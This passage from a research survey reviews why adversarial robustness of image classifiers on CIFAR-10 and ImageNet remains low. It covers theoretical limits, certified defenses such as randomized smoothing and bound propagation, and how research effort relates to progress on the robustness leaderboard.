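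The size of the changes matters when applying this result to the leaderboard. The ImageNet test allows a change of at most 4/255 to every colour value, which for a 224-by-224 image has an ℓ2 size of about 6. Gaziv and colleagues used changes up to five times that size for their main results. Even with their most effective network, people chose the intended animal more than 10% of the time only once the changes reached a size of 9. Invalid images are therefore probably rarer in the standard ImageNet test than on CIFAR-10, where the limit is twice as large and the images are tiny. No one has yet measured an ImageNet ceiling with human raters.

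People cope much better with image changes that don't come from a robust network. Zimmerli and colleagues laid semi-transparent geometric masks over ImageNet photographs and asked six people to sort them into ten classes. The people averaged more than 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while the accuracy of several models fell sharply even with the faintest masks.

Building networks that see more like people would not necessarily make them more robust. Across 144 models, Hoak, Li and McDaniel found only a weak overall correlation between resemblance to human vision and accuracy under AutoAttack.

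## Why is robustness hard to learn?

Robust accuracy might stay low because no highly robust classifier exists, because learning one takes far more data or a far larger network than researchers have used, or because training fails to find a classifier that the existing data would support. In the first case, more effort could not help. In the second, researchers could make progress with enough resources to gather more data or train larger networks. In the third, a new idea for training could raise robust accuracy quite suddenly. On CIFAR-10, a much better classifier very probably exists, and the gains from adding photographs and synthetic images suggest both that there is too little data and that training uses it poorly.

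### Do the classes overlap?

If an attacker can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same image, no classifier can get both right. The standard test lets the attacker change each colour value by about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this is possible only if the two pictures differ by at most about 0.063 in every value. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched CIFAR-10 for the closest pairs of images from different classes. The closest pair of training images differed by 0.212 in at least one value, and the closest pair of a test image and a training image differed by 0.220.

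Yang and colleagues also proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. If every possible cat picture is at least 2r from every possible dog picture, the classifier can measure the distance from its input to the nearest possible cat and the nearest possible dog, and pick the closer one. An attack that moves a cat picture by less than r leaves it less than r from the nearest possible cat and more than r from the nearest possible dog, so the answer stays "cat". But this method requires every possible cat and dog picture. In a training set, the nearest dog may be closer to the input than the nearest cat, even when the input is a cat.

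The measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem. A distance of 0.212 means only that one of the 3,072 values differs by 54 brightness levels, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ that much in at least one value. Yang and colleagues accept that closer pairs could exist outside the dataset, but argue that they must be rare because none appear in the test set.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated the lowest error any classifier could achieve on two classes under attack. They formed as many pairs as possible of images from opposite classes that an attacker could make identical, using each image at most once. A classifier must get at least one image in each pair wrong. With 2,000 images per class and 200 such pairs, it would misclassify at least 200 of 4,000 images, or 5%. For CIFAR-10's cats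 and horses, the classes were so far apart in the ℓ∞ norm that the calculation gave no useful minimum. Under an ℓ2 limit, adversarially trained networks made more errors than the minimum, and the gap grew as the attacker was allowed larger changes. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also derived limits that depend on the classes and not on the classifier. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) describes extensions to more than two classes.

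Zhang and Sun (2024) reached a much more pessimistic result in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculating that no classifier can be provably robust on more than 67.49% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 2/255. The limit comes from the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier when some images could belong to more than one class, such as an animal seen from behind that could be a cat or a dog. Requiring the same label for everything within the budget around an image makes the classes overlap more, which raises this error. On one artificial dataset, the error rose from 5.39% to 9.66%.

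The CIFAR-10 record makes this limit hard to believe. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues withstood the best known attacks on 73.71% of test images at 8/255, and any image that is safe at that budget is also safe at 2/255. For the limit to hold, those attacks would have to be missing adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images. More likely, the limit rests on a poor estimate of how the classes are distributed. Zhang and Sun had to infer the distribution from tens of thousands of images in a 3,072-dimensional space. Their method spreads each image over its surroundings, which can easily make classes overlap.

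Classes do overlap to some extent, and overlap would impose a ceiling on accuracy that no amount of data, network size or ingenuity could raise. Zhang and Sun note that when people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, more than a third had no single fixed label. But one dissenting answer was enough to put an image in that group, so the unavoidable error could still be small. Judging by the invalid images that people also misread, the ceiling on the standard test seems to be near 90%, which is too high to explain scores in the seventies.

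### How much data does robustness need?

Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An image consists of d values drawn from

x ~ N(y · θ, σ²I),

which means that it is the class's average pattern, θ or −θ, plus independent noise of standard deviation σ in every value. The pattern has length √d, so its values are typically about 1 in size. Schmidt and colleagues set the noise so that a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number of examples n needed for robustness to changes of size ε then lies in the range

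c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants that they do not specify. The lower limit applies to every possible learning method. Below it, a classifier does hardly better than guessing under attack.

For example, suppose each image has d = 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10. The average cat is +1 in every value and the average dog is −1, with noise of 4.5, and the attacker can change each value by up to 0.5. The classifier's weights are the average of its training examples, with the signs of the dog examples flipped first.

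| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 1% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 53% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

Weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On a clean image the noise largely cancels, but an attacker can exploit every weight, including the useless ones. Averaging more examples reduces the noise, and larger images require more examples. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a classifier would need roughly seven times as many examples to be robust at the same ε. But photographs are not noisy copies of one pattern, so the theorem can't predict how many images a real dataset needs.

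The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second data model in which every value is +1 or −1. An attack smaller than 1 can't change a value's sign, so a classifier that first rounds each value back to ±1 needs only one example to become robust. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding step reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robust training. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A classifier's design can therefore replace a large amount of data, but only if it suits the images.

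Real networks behave much as the theory predicts. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that resisted attacks on nearly all CIFAR-10 training images but on only 47% of test images. On SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) showed that in the Gaussian model, one labelled example is enough if the learner also has many unlabelled ones. This agrees with the large gain from training on web photographs with machine-made labels.

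The gains from synthetic images need further explanation, because the diffusion model learned only from photographs the classifier already had. So those photographs must have been enough to train a better classifier than adversarial training had produced from them. Yang and colleagues got a similar but smaller gain without adding images by using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout raised a TRADES network's accuracy under PGD from 48.58% to 52.32%.

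The sample-size theory helps explain why adding synthetic images stopped helping, since the generator probably had little left to learn from the photographs. New photographs might still help. The jump in robust accuracy on ImageNet after training on more than a billion web pictures is consistent with this, although the networks and the amount of computation also grew.

### How large must the network be?

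Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes a much larger model than merely fitting it. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small L means that small attacks have small effects. For a model with p adjustable weights that fits n noisy examples of dimension d more closely than the noise should allow, they showed that L is at least about

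√(nd/p).

To keep L near 1, p must be about n × d.

The proof begins with one fixed model. On the high-dimensional data that the theorem covers, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match a set of random labels. The probability of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family of models with p weights contains roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions. The family is likely to contain a function that fits only if p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the law.

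For a real dataset, the answer depends heavily on what counts as the dimension. Images have thousands of values but vary in far fewer independent ways, and Bubeck and Sellke hope this smaller effective dimension is the right one to use. The table applies n × d to the CIFAR-10 training sets, with an effective dimension of 20 as an example.

| Training images | Weights needed, d = 3,072 | Weights needed, d = 20 |
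|---|---|---|
| 50,000 photographs | 150 million | 1 million |
| 50 million synthetic images | 150 billion | 1 billion |
| 300 million synthetic images | 900 billion | 6 billion |

The record networks trained on the synthetic sets had 267 million and 366 million weights. Under both assumptions, they would be large enough for the photographs alone but too small for the synthetic sets. But the law covers only models that fit their training data below the noise level, so stopping training earlier can avoid it. Bubeck and Sellke see support for this in Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping prevents robust overfitting.

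"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" argues that to fit its training data robustly, a network needs roughly as many weights as the number of training images multiplied by their effective dimension. The paper compares this law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on 60,000 handwritten digits, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million. For ImageNet, the paper suggests 10 to 100 billion weights, at least ten times more than any robust network had at the time, but calls the discussion "highly speculative". That estimate assumes 14 million images, about eleven times as many as in the common version of ImageNet. The paper also cites a study that estimates ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would reduce the requirement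 to about 560 million weights.

There are other reasons not to treat n × d as a target. The theorem concerns the ℓ2 norm and the fit to training images, while the standard test uses ℓ∞ and new images. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that for general data, the number of weights may need to grow only in proportion to n. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later extensions, including one to common classification losses.

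The law predicts that larger networks will help, especially as the training set grows. Results on ImageNet are consistent with this, since the largest transformers outperformed smaller ones only when trained on more images. On CIFAR-10, however, the effect is modest. By Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, even an infinitely large network would have added only 4.4 points to their record robust accuracy, so network size is not the main obstacle there.

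### Can accuracy and robustness conflict?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The correct label is either +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each a random number whose average is shifted slightly towards the label.

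Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature and 10,000 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

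No classifier can have both advantages. After the attack, the strong feature usually points to the true class and the weak ones point to the other class. An unaltered input from the other class shows the same pattern in the 5% of cases where its strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of those cases, so it must follow the weak features at least four times out of five when they disagree with the strong one. Under attack, it is therefore correct at most a fifth of 95% of the time, or 19%. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy.

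Yang and colleagues object that real images do not meet the conditions of this example. In the example, accuracy and robustness conflict only if the attack is at least as large as the distance between the two classes' average weak features, and the classes overlap because the random noise can be arbitrarily large. In CIFAR-10, the nearest images of different classes are several times the attack budget apart.

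If the trade-off in the example also applied to the standard test, networks that had reached its limit could gain robust accuracy only by losing clean accuracy, even with more data or larger networks. Clean and robust accuracy have both risen since 2019, so current networks must be well short of any unavoidable trade-off. Adversarial training does still lower clean accuracy when the network and data stay the same.

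### Patterns that people do not notice

Real photographs also contain weak features like those in this example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain faint patterns that help predict the correct class but that a small change can reverse. They call these non-robust features. Ordinary training rewards the use of anything predictive, so a network learns these patterns along with features such as ears and tails.

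"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the patterns that fool classifiers carry real information. In its main experiment, the researchers took a CIFAR-10 image, such as a dog, chose another class at random, such as cat, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the altered images and their new labels, and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images.

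| How they chose the new label | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| By a fixed rule for each class, such as dog to cat | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network had seen almost no pictures that a person would consider correctly labelled, so it must have learned from the small changes to the images. Assigning labels by a fixed rule is a harder test, because the visible content of every training image then consistently points to the wrong class.

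In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a considerably more robust network than ordinary training on the original images. The vulnerability therefore comes at least partly from the data and doesn't depend on one training method.

Other researchers replied with qualifications, some of which Ilyas and colleagues describe in their paper. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify normal images, so some adversarial examples are simply errors of one network. Gabriel Goh found that robust features leak into the randomly labelled images and could account for a small part of the accuracy, but leakage can't explain the fixed-rule result, because leaked features there would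 point to the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposed that a feature is truly useful only if it remains useful across different ways of learning, and concluded that non-robust features are not real features in this sense.

On this theory, more data and larger networks will not make ordinary training robust, because new images contain the same fragile patterns. The ordinary network on RobustBench, which has no robust accuracy, is consistent with this. The theory also explains why a network loses clean accuracy when adversarial training forces it to ignore predictive patterns. It is much less useful for predicting how much adversarial training can improve robustness, since that depends on how much information the remaining features hold.

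### Features that interfere with each other

Superposition may explain why robustness is hard to learn. A network represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its internal values. In superposition, it represents more features than it has values, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and activating one feature slightly activates others. This disturbance is normally small because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a "cat" feature has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 others, raising each of those by 0.1 changes the "cat" feature by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

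Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether packing more features into a network makes it more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 values and then reconstruct them. These networks pack in more features when the features occur more rarely. Vulnerability rose with the amount of packing, except for a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. The effect also ran in the other direction, since adversarial training reduced the packing. In one comparison, the ordinary network had twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

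The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's internal values from a small number of active features. The autoencoders worked better on more robust ImageNet networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. Nobody had a way to reduce superposition directly in such a network, so they could not test whether doing so would make it more robust. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it, and presents superposition as a complement to other explanations.

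If a robust network must pack its features less tightly, it can store fewer of them, so it should need to be larger and should have lower clean accuracy than a standard network of the same size. Both effects have been observed. But increasing network size has added only a few points to recent CIFAR-10 scores, so a lack of room for features is unlikely to be the main cause of the remaining gap.

### Classes that fill the space of images

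A classifier also has to avoid assigning a class to images that show nothing from that class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied all the images that a network assigns to a particular class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled these images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident enough. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples vary, using the participation ratio that Mehouachi and Jabari used for gradients. Here the ratio is applied to the variance in each direction and has a maximum of 3,072.

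The set of real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10, while the set of images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a class had a dimension of about 3,060. Those images looked like noise. A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to almost any image. In a simplified model of images with 3,072 values, the average squared distance from a random image to such a region was about 50, compared with about 500 for a region of low dimension. An attacker therefore needs to change an image only slightly to move it into a wrong class.

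Salvatore and colleagues then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and the regions moved farther from random images. Even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs. In Peng and colleagues' network, which has 71.07% robust accuracy, samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions (80 to 140) were recognisable as deer, dogs and horses. Samples from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy looked like noise. ImageNet networks showed the same overall trend.

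These results show a correlation, and a robust network might have smaller regions because it is robust. The confidence threshold of 90% may also account for part of the fall in dimension. Robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often exceed 95%, so the threshold selects much more extreme images for the robust networks.

The theory predicts that extra data or larger networks will raise robust accuracy only as far as they shrink these regions. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that synthetic images helped by bringing the regions closer to real photographs, which would fit the record. The theory also suggests a new approach, training a network to reduce the dimension directly. None of the 18 networks was trained this way, so whether it would make a classifier more robust is unknown.

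## Have defenses with mathematical guarantees done better?

Defenses with mathematical guarantees protect fewer images than adversarial training, but no later attack can overturn a correct guarantee. On the standard CIFAR-10 test, the highest proven accuracy is 41.78%. Even the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### What a guarantee settles

A classifier has certified robustness on an image if there is a proof that no change within the perturbation budget alters its answer. The proof covers every possible attack, so no later attack can succeed on that image within the same norm and budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound.

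*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) measured both bounds for two seven-layer networks of the same design under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Training for certification | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

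The adversarially trained network is probably more robust, but the verification software could not prove it robust on any image, even with up to ten minutes per image. Because exact verification takes too long on ordinary networks, designers train networks to be easy to verify. Here, that lowered clean accuracy by 23 points and accuracy under attack by about five points.

A guarantee covers only the norm and budget for which it was proved. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes BRONet, a network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 21.0%.

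Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, also point out that a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. The software that issues certificates can be wrong too. The paper describes a formal check of one published certifier that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the faulty program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits as robust within a distance that contained adversarial examples.

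### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a guarantee from almost any classifier, however large. They classify many copies of the image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added to every colour value, and take the most common answer as the prediction. The classifier has to train on noisy images, or it will label the copies badly.

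To certify an image, the software first uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. It then classifies 100,000 new copies and calculates a value p that is, with 99.9% confidence, no higher than the winner's true share of the vote. The certified radius, measured in the ℓ2 norm, is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. It is zero when p is one half, so a bare majority provides no certified robustness.

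Suppose σ = 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies come out as "cat". The lower bound p is about 0.897, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.26, and the certified radius is 0.63. When an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Cohen and colleagues proved that "cat" loses the most votes if the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. In that worst case its share becomes

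Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve to the left of z.

| Size of the attacker's change (ℓ2) | Lowest possible share for "cat" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 68% |
| 0.63 | 50% |

The method works because the noise is much larger than the attack. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 size of about 28, compared with 0.63 for the attack.

Certifying a larger radius requires either more noise, which lowers accuracy, or far more votes. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the radius in this example would be only about 1.9. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) calls too high for security-critical uses.

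Smoothing provided the first guarantees on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 sampled images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) reports that the same method certified 61% of CIFAR-10 images at 0.25 and 22% at 1.0.

The next large gain came from diffusion models. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), a diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. Unlike the purification defenses without guarantees, this method still takes a vote over the copies, so the proof still applies. It certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Part of the 22-point rise over Cohen and colleagues' result came from a much better classifier, which had 88.6% accuracy on clean images.

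*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra denoising steps add randomness and lower clean accuracy. Diffusion-based smoothing still came out ahead on ImageNet in the comparison by *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), whose own method is 9 to 12 times faster.

Smoothing is poorly suited to the standard ℓ∞ test. A change of 8 levels in all 3,072 colour values has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, so a smoothing certificate would need at least that radius to cover every change the test allows. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a smoothing method that certifies 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75, but only 12.5% at 2.0.

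### Bound propagation

For ℓ∞ budgets, researchers more often calculate how far an attack could move each value inside the network. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, starts with the permitted range of every pixel and works out a range for every value in the next layer, and so on up to the class scores. If a layer's inputs lie between l and u, its outputs before the activation lie between

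W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ holds the layer's positive weights, W⁻ its negative ones, and b is a constant. The image is safe if the correct class must beat every other class even at the worst ends of these ranges.

The ranges are often too wide. For example, a network might have one pixel x, originally 100, and two inner values, 2x − 150 and x − 50. The lead of "cat" over "dog" is the first inner value minus the second, plus 20.

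| | Budget of 4 levels | Budget of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x | 96 to 104 | 92 to 108 |
| Range of 2x − 150 | 42 to 58 | 34 to 66 |
| Range of x − 50 | 46 to 54 | 42 to 58 |
| Lowest lead according to the bounds | 42 − 54 + 20 = 8 | 34 − 58 + 20 = −4 |
| Lowest lead in reality | 16 | 12 |

"Cat" scores highest throughout both budgets, but the method can prove this only for the smaller one. At the larger budget of 8 levels, it combines the first inner value at x = 92 with the second at x = 108, though the pixel cannot have both values. Tighter methods take into account that both inner values depend on the same pixel, so they certify more images on an already trained network.

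Certified training bases the loss on the calculated worst-case lead. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that training with the loose interval bounds often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter ones. This is surprising, because tighter bounds penalise the network less for attacks that cannot happen. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) attributes the result to the way tight bounds can jump or change direction sharply when the weights change slightly, while interval bounds change more smoothly. Gradient descent relies on small steps having predictable effects, so it struggles to find good weights with tight bounds.

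Newer methods mix the loose bounds with an ordinary attack. One of them, CC-IBP, trains on

(1 − α) · (lead under attack) + α · (lowest lead according to the bounds).

De Palma used α = 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255, so the larger budget needed far more weight on the pessimistic bounds. After training, a slower verifier splits each hard case into smaller ones until it finds a proof or runs out of time. De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, also trains the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained network.

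### The certified record under the ℓ∞ norm

In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues reached a record certified accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation budget of 8/255. By 2023, the record had risen by 9.5 points.

| Year | Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Huan Zhang and colleagues | 32.24% |
| 2021 | Interval bounds with improved training | 34.97% |
| 2022 | SortNet | 40.39% |
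| 2023 | SortNet with synthetic images | 41.78% |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 35.52% |

SortNet replaces the usual network design with one that limits how much each layer can amplify a change, so the guarantee follows from the network's structure. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added images from a diffusion model to the training data, which raised SortNet's score by 1.39 points. De Palma still treats SortNet as the leader at this perturbation size in 2026, so the record has not improved for about three years.

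The best adversarially trained model scored 65.87% on the same test in 2020, and the leaderboard record is now 73.71%. The gap between the adversarial training and certified records has hardly changed, from about 34 points to 32. This gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a guarantee, because the adversarially trained record holders are far larger and use more data. On De Palma's identical seven-layer networks, the certified score on the full test set was only about six points below the adversarially trained network's score under attack.

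At a budget of 2/255, methods that combine attacks with bounds reach much higher certified accuracy than SortNet's 56.94%. The best of these before CC-Dist reached 64.41%, and CC-Dist reached 64.60% with 81.55% clean accuracy. Certified accuracy has therefore nearly levelled off at this budget too, although clean accuracy is still improving.

Guarantees under the ℓ∞ norm remain weak on ImageNet. Researchers usually shrink the images to 64 by 64 pixels and allow changes of only 1/255, a quarter of the standard budget. Plain interval bounds gave a certified accuracy of 6.13% in this setting, and CC-Dist raised the record from 13.30% to 13.96%. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 25.34% under AutoAttack.

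### The certified record under the ℓ2 norm

Progress has been steadier for small ℓ2 budgets, mainly with networks whose Lipschitz constant L, the limit on how fast the output can change, is known. If the correct class leads its closest rival by M, no change smaller than

M / (√2 · L)

can alter the answer. One ordinary forward pass therefore gives both the prediction and its certificate.

A large lead does not guarantee a robust prediction unless L is also small. In an example by Brau and colleagues, the correct class led by 10.2 in an ordinary network, but changing the image by about 0.07 erased the lead. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

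Without extra images, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 rose from 62.6% in 2021 to 64.8% in 2023, 70.6% in 2025 and 73.2% in 2026. A perturbation of 36/255 is tiny, equivalent to changing every colour value by about two thirds of a brightness level. The 2026 result comes from LipNeXt, a network by Hu and colleagues. Its weight matrices rotate the data without stretching it, and a special training step preserves this property with little enough computation to train networks with billions of weights. The next table shows the separate effects of design, size and data on CIFAR-10.

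| Network | Synthetic images | Certified at ℓ2 36/255 | Certified at ℓ2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million weights | No | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | Yes | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Synthetic images had the largest effect at both budgets. Without them, the larger LipNeXt did worse at 108/255 because it overfitted, as adversarially trained networks do. As in adversarial training, additional images also seem to help less as the training set grows. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

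On ImageNet, LipNeXt reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, with two billion weights and no synthetic images. The previous record was 40.7%, set by BRONet with 86 million weights and synthetic images. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt reached 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. That is still below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues certified by smoothing in 2019, though their certificates are probabilistic and cover only a sample of the images.

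### Did changing the method bring faster returns?

Some new methods for certified defense raised accuracy much faster than refinements of the old one. At ℓ∞ 8/255, five years of work on training with interval bounds raised certified accuracy from 34.97% to 35.52%, while SortNet's new design gained 5.4 points over the same starting point in one year. Smoothing made guarantees possible on full-size photographs, and diffusion denoisers later sharply raised certified accuracy on them.

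These are only the changes that succeeded, so they don't show how much a typical new idea would help. SortNet's advantage also disappeared at a perturbation size of 2/255, where combining attacks with the old bounds worked better. Later attacks can't lower guaranteed scores, but those scores are no higher than the ones from adversarial training.

The stall at 8/255 is also only weak evidence that certified training has reached a limit, because researchers have scaled it up much less than adversarial training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network, to match earlier work.

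## What do slow returns show about sensitivity to effort?

Slow returns show that each further gain takes more effort than the last. They don't show how much difference the effort made, which depends on what would have happened if researchers had worked more or less. That can't be observed, so it has to be estimated from models of research and details of the record. These suggest that the past decade is only weak evidence that more effort does little to improve robust classification, and even weaker evidence about other problems.

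### Effort as a counterfactual

A problem's effort-sensitivity is how much the outcome would change if people put more or less effort into solving it. Suppose half as many researchers had worked on adversarial examples since 2017. If the best robust accuracy in 2024 would still have been 73%, the problem was insensitive to effort over that range. If it would have been 60%, effort mattered a lot.

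The answer also depends on the date, because extra effort often makes a result come sooner without changing whether it comes at all. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) uses this idea to value research in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. If a field will spend R in the year it finds a solution, one extra unit spent now brings the solution forward by about 1/R years. From 2019 to 2024, researchers wrote about 1,600 papers a year on adversarial examples, so 160 extra papers would have brought later results forward by about five weeks, assuming they were as useful as the others. Cotton-Barratt also assumes other funders don't respond, although early work can attract money to a field and crowding can drive it away.

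*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a similar quantity, tractability, as the share of a problem that gets solved divided by the percentage increase in resources. This is a marginal return, the gain from adding a little more effort to what a field already has. It can be very different from the average return, which is the total gain divided by the total effort. Up to 2024, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 30 points while researchers published about 9,000 papers, or one point for every 300 papers. Since then they have published about 7,500 more, and the best published score has risen by 1.3 points, or about one point for every 6,000 papers.

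A field can gain little from more of the same work and still gain a lot from a different kind of work. For example, Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that stopping training early matched almost all the gains from newer training algorithms. Early stopping needs no extra computation, and someone could have tried it in 2017.

### How much of the gap has closed?

Any estimate of the share solved depends on what counts as "solved". From 2017 to 2024, the CIFAR-10 record rose from 44.04% to 73.71%, a gain of 29.67 points. The table compares this gain with the distance from the 2017 score to several possible ceilings.

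| Ceiling | Robust accuracy at the ceiling | Points still missing | Share of the 2017 gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 100% | 26.3 | 53% |
| Human level | 90.46% | 16.8 | 64% |
| Limit of the main scaling formula | 89.8% | 16.1 | 65% |
| Limit of the variant formula | About 87% | About 13 | 69% |

The lower ceilings make past effort look more productive and leave less for future effort to gain. These ceilings are uncertain, and the human level is based on only three raters. Counting the vision transformer's 74.97% from 2025 would raise the share of the gap closed to 55% if the ceiling is a perfect score, or 67% if it is the human level.

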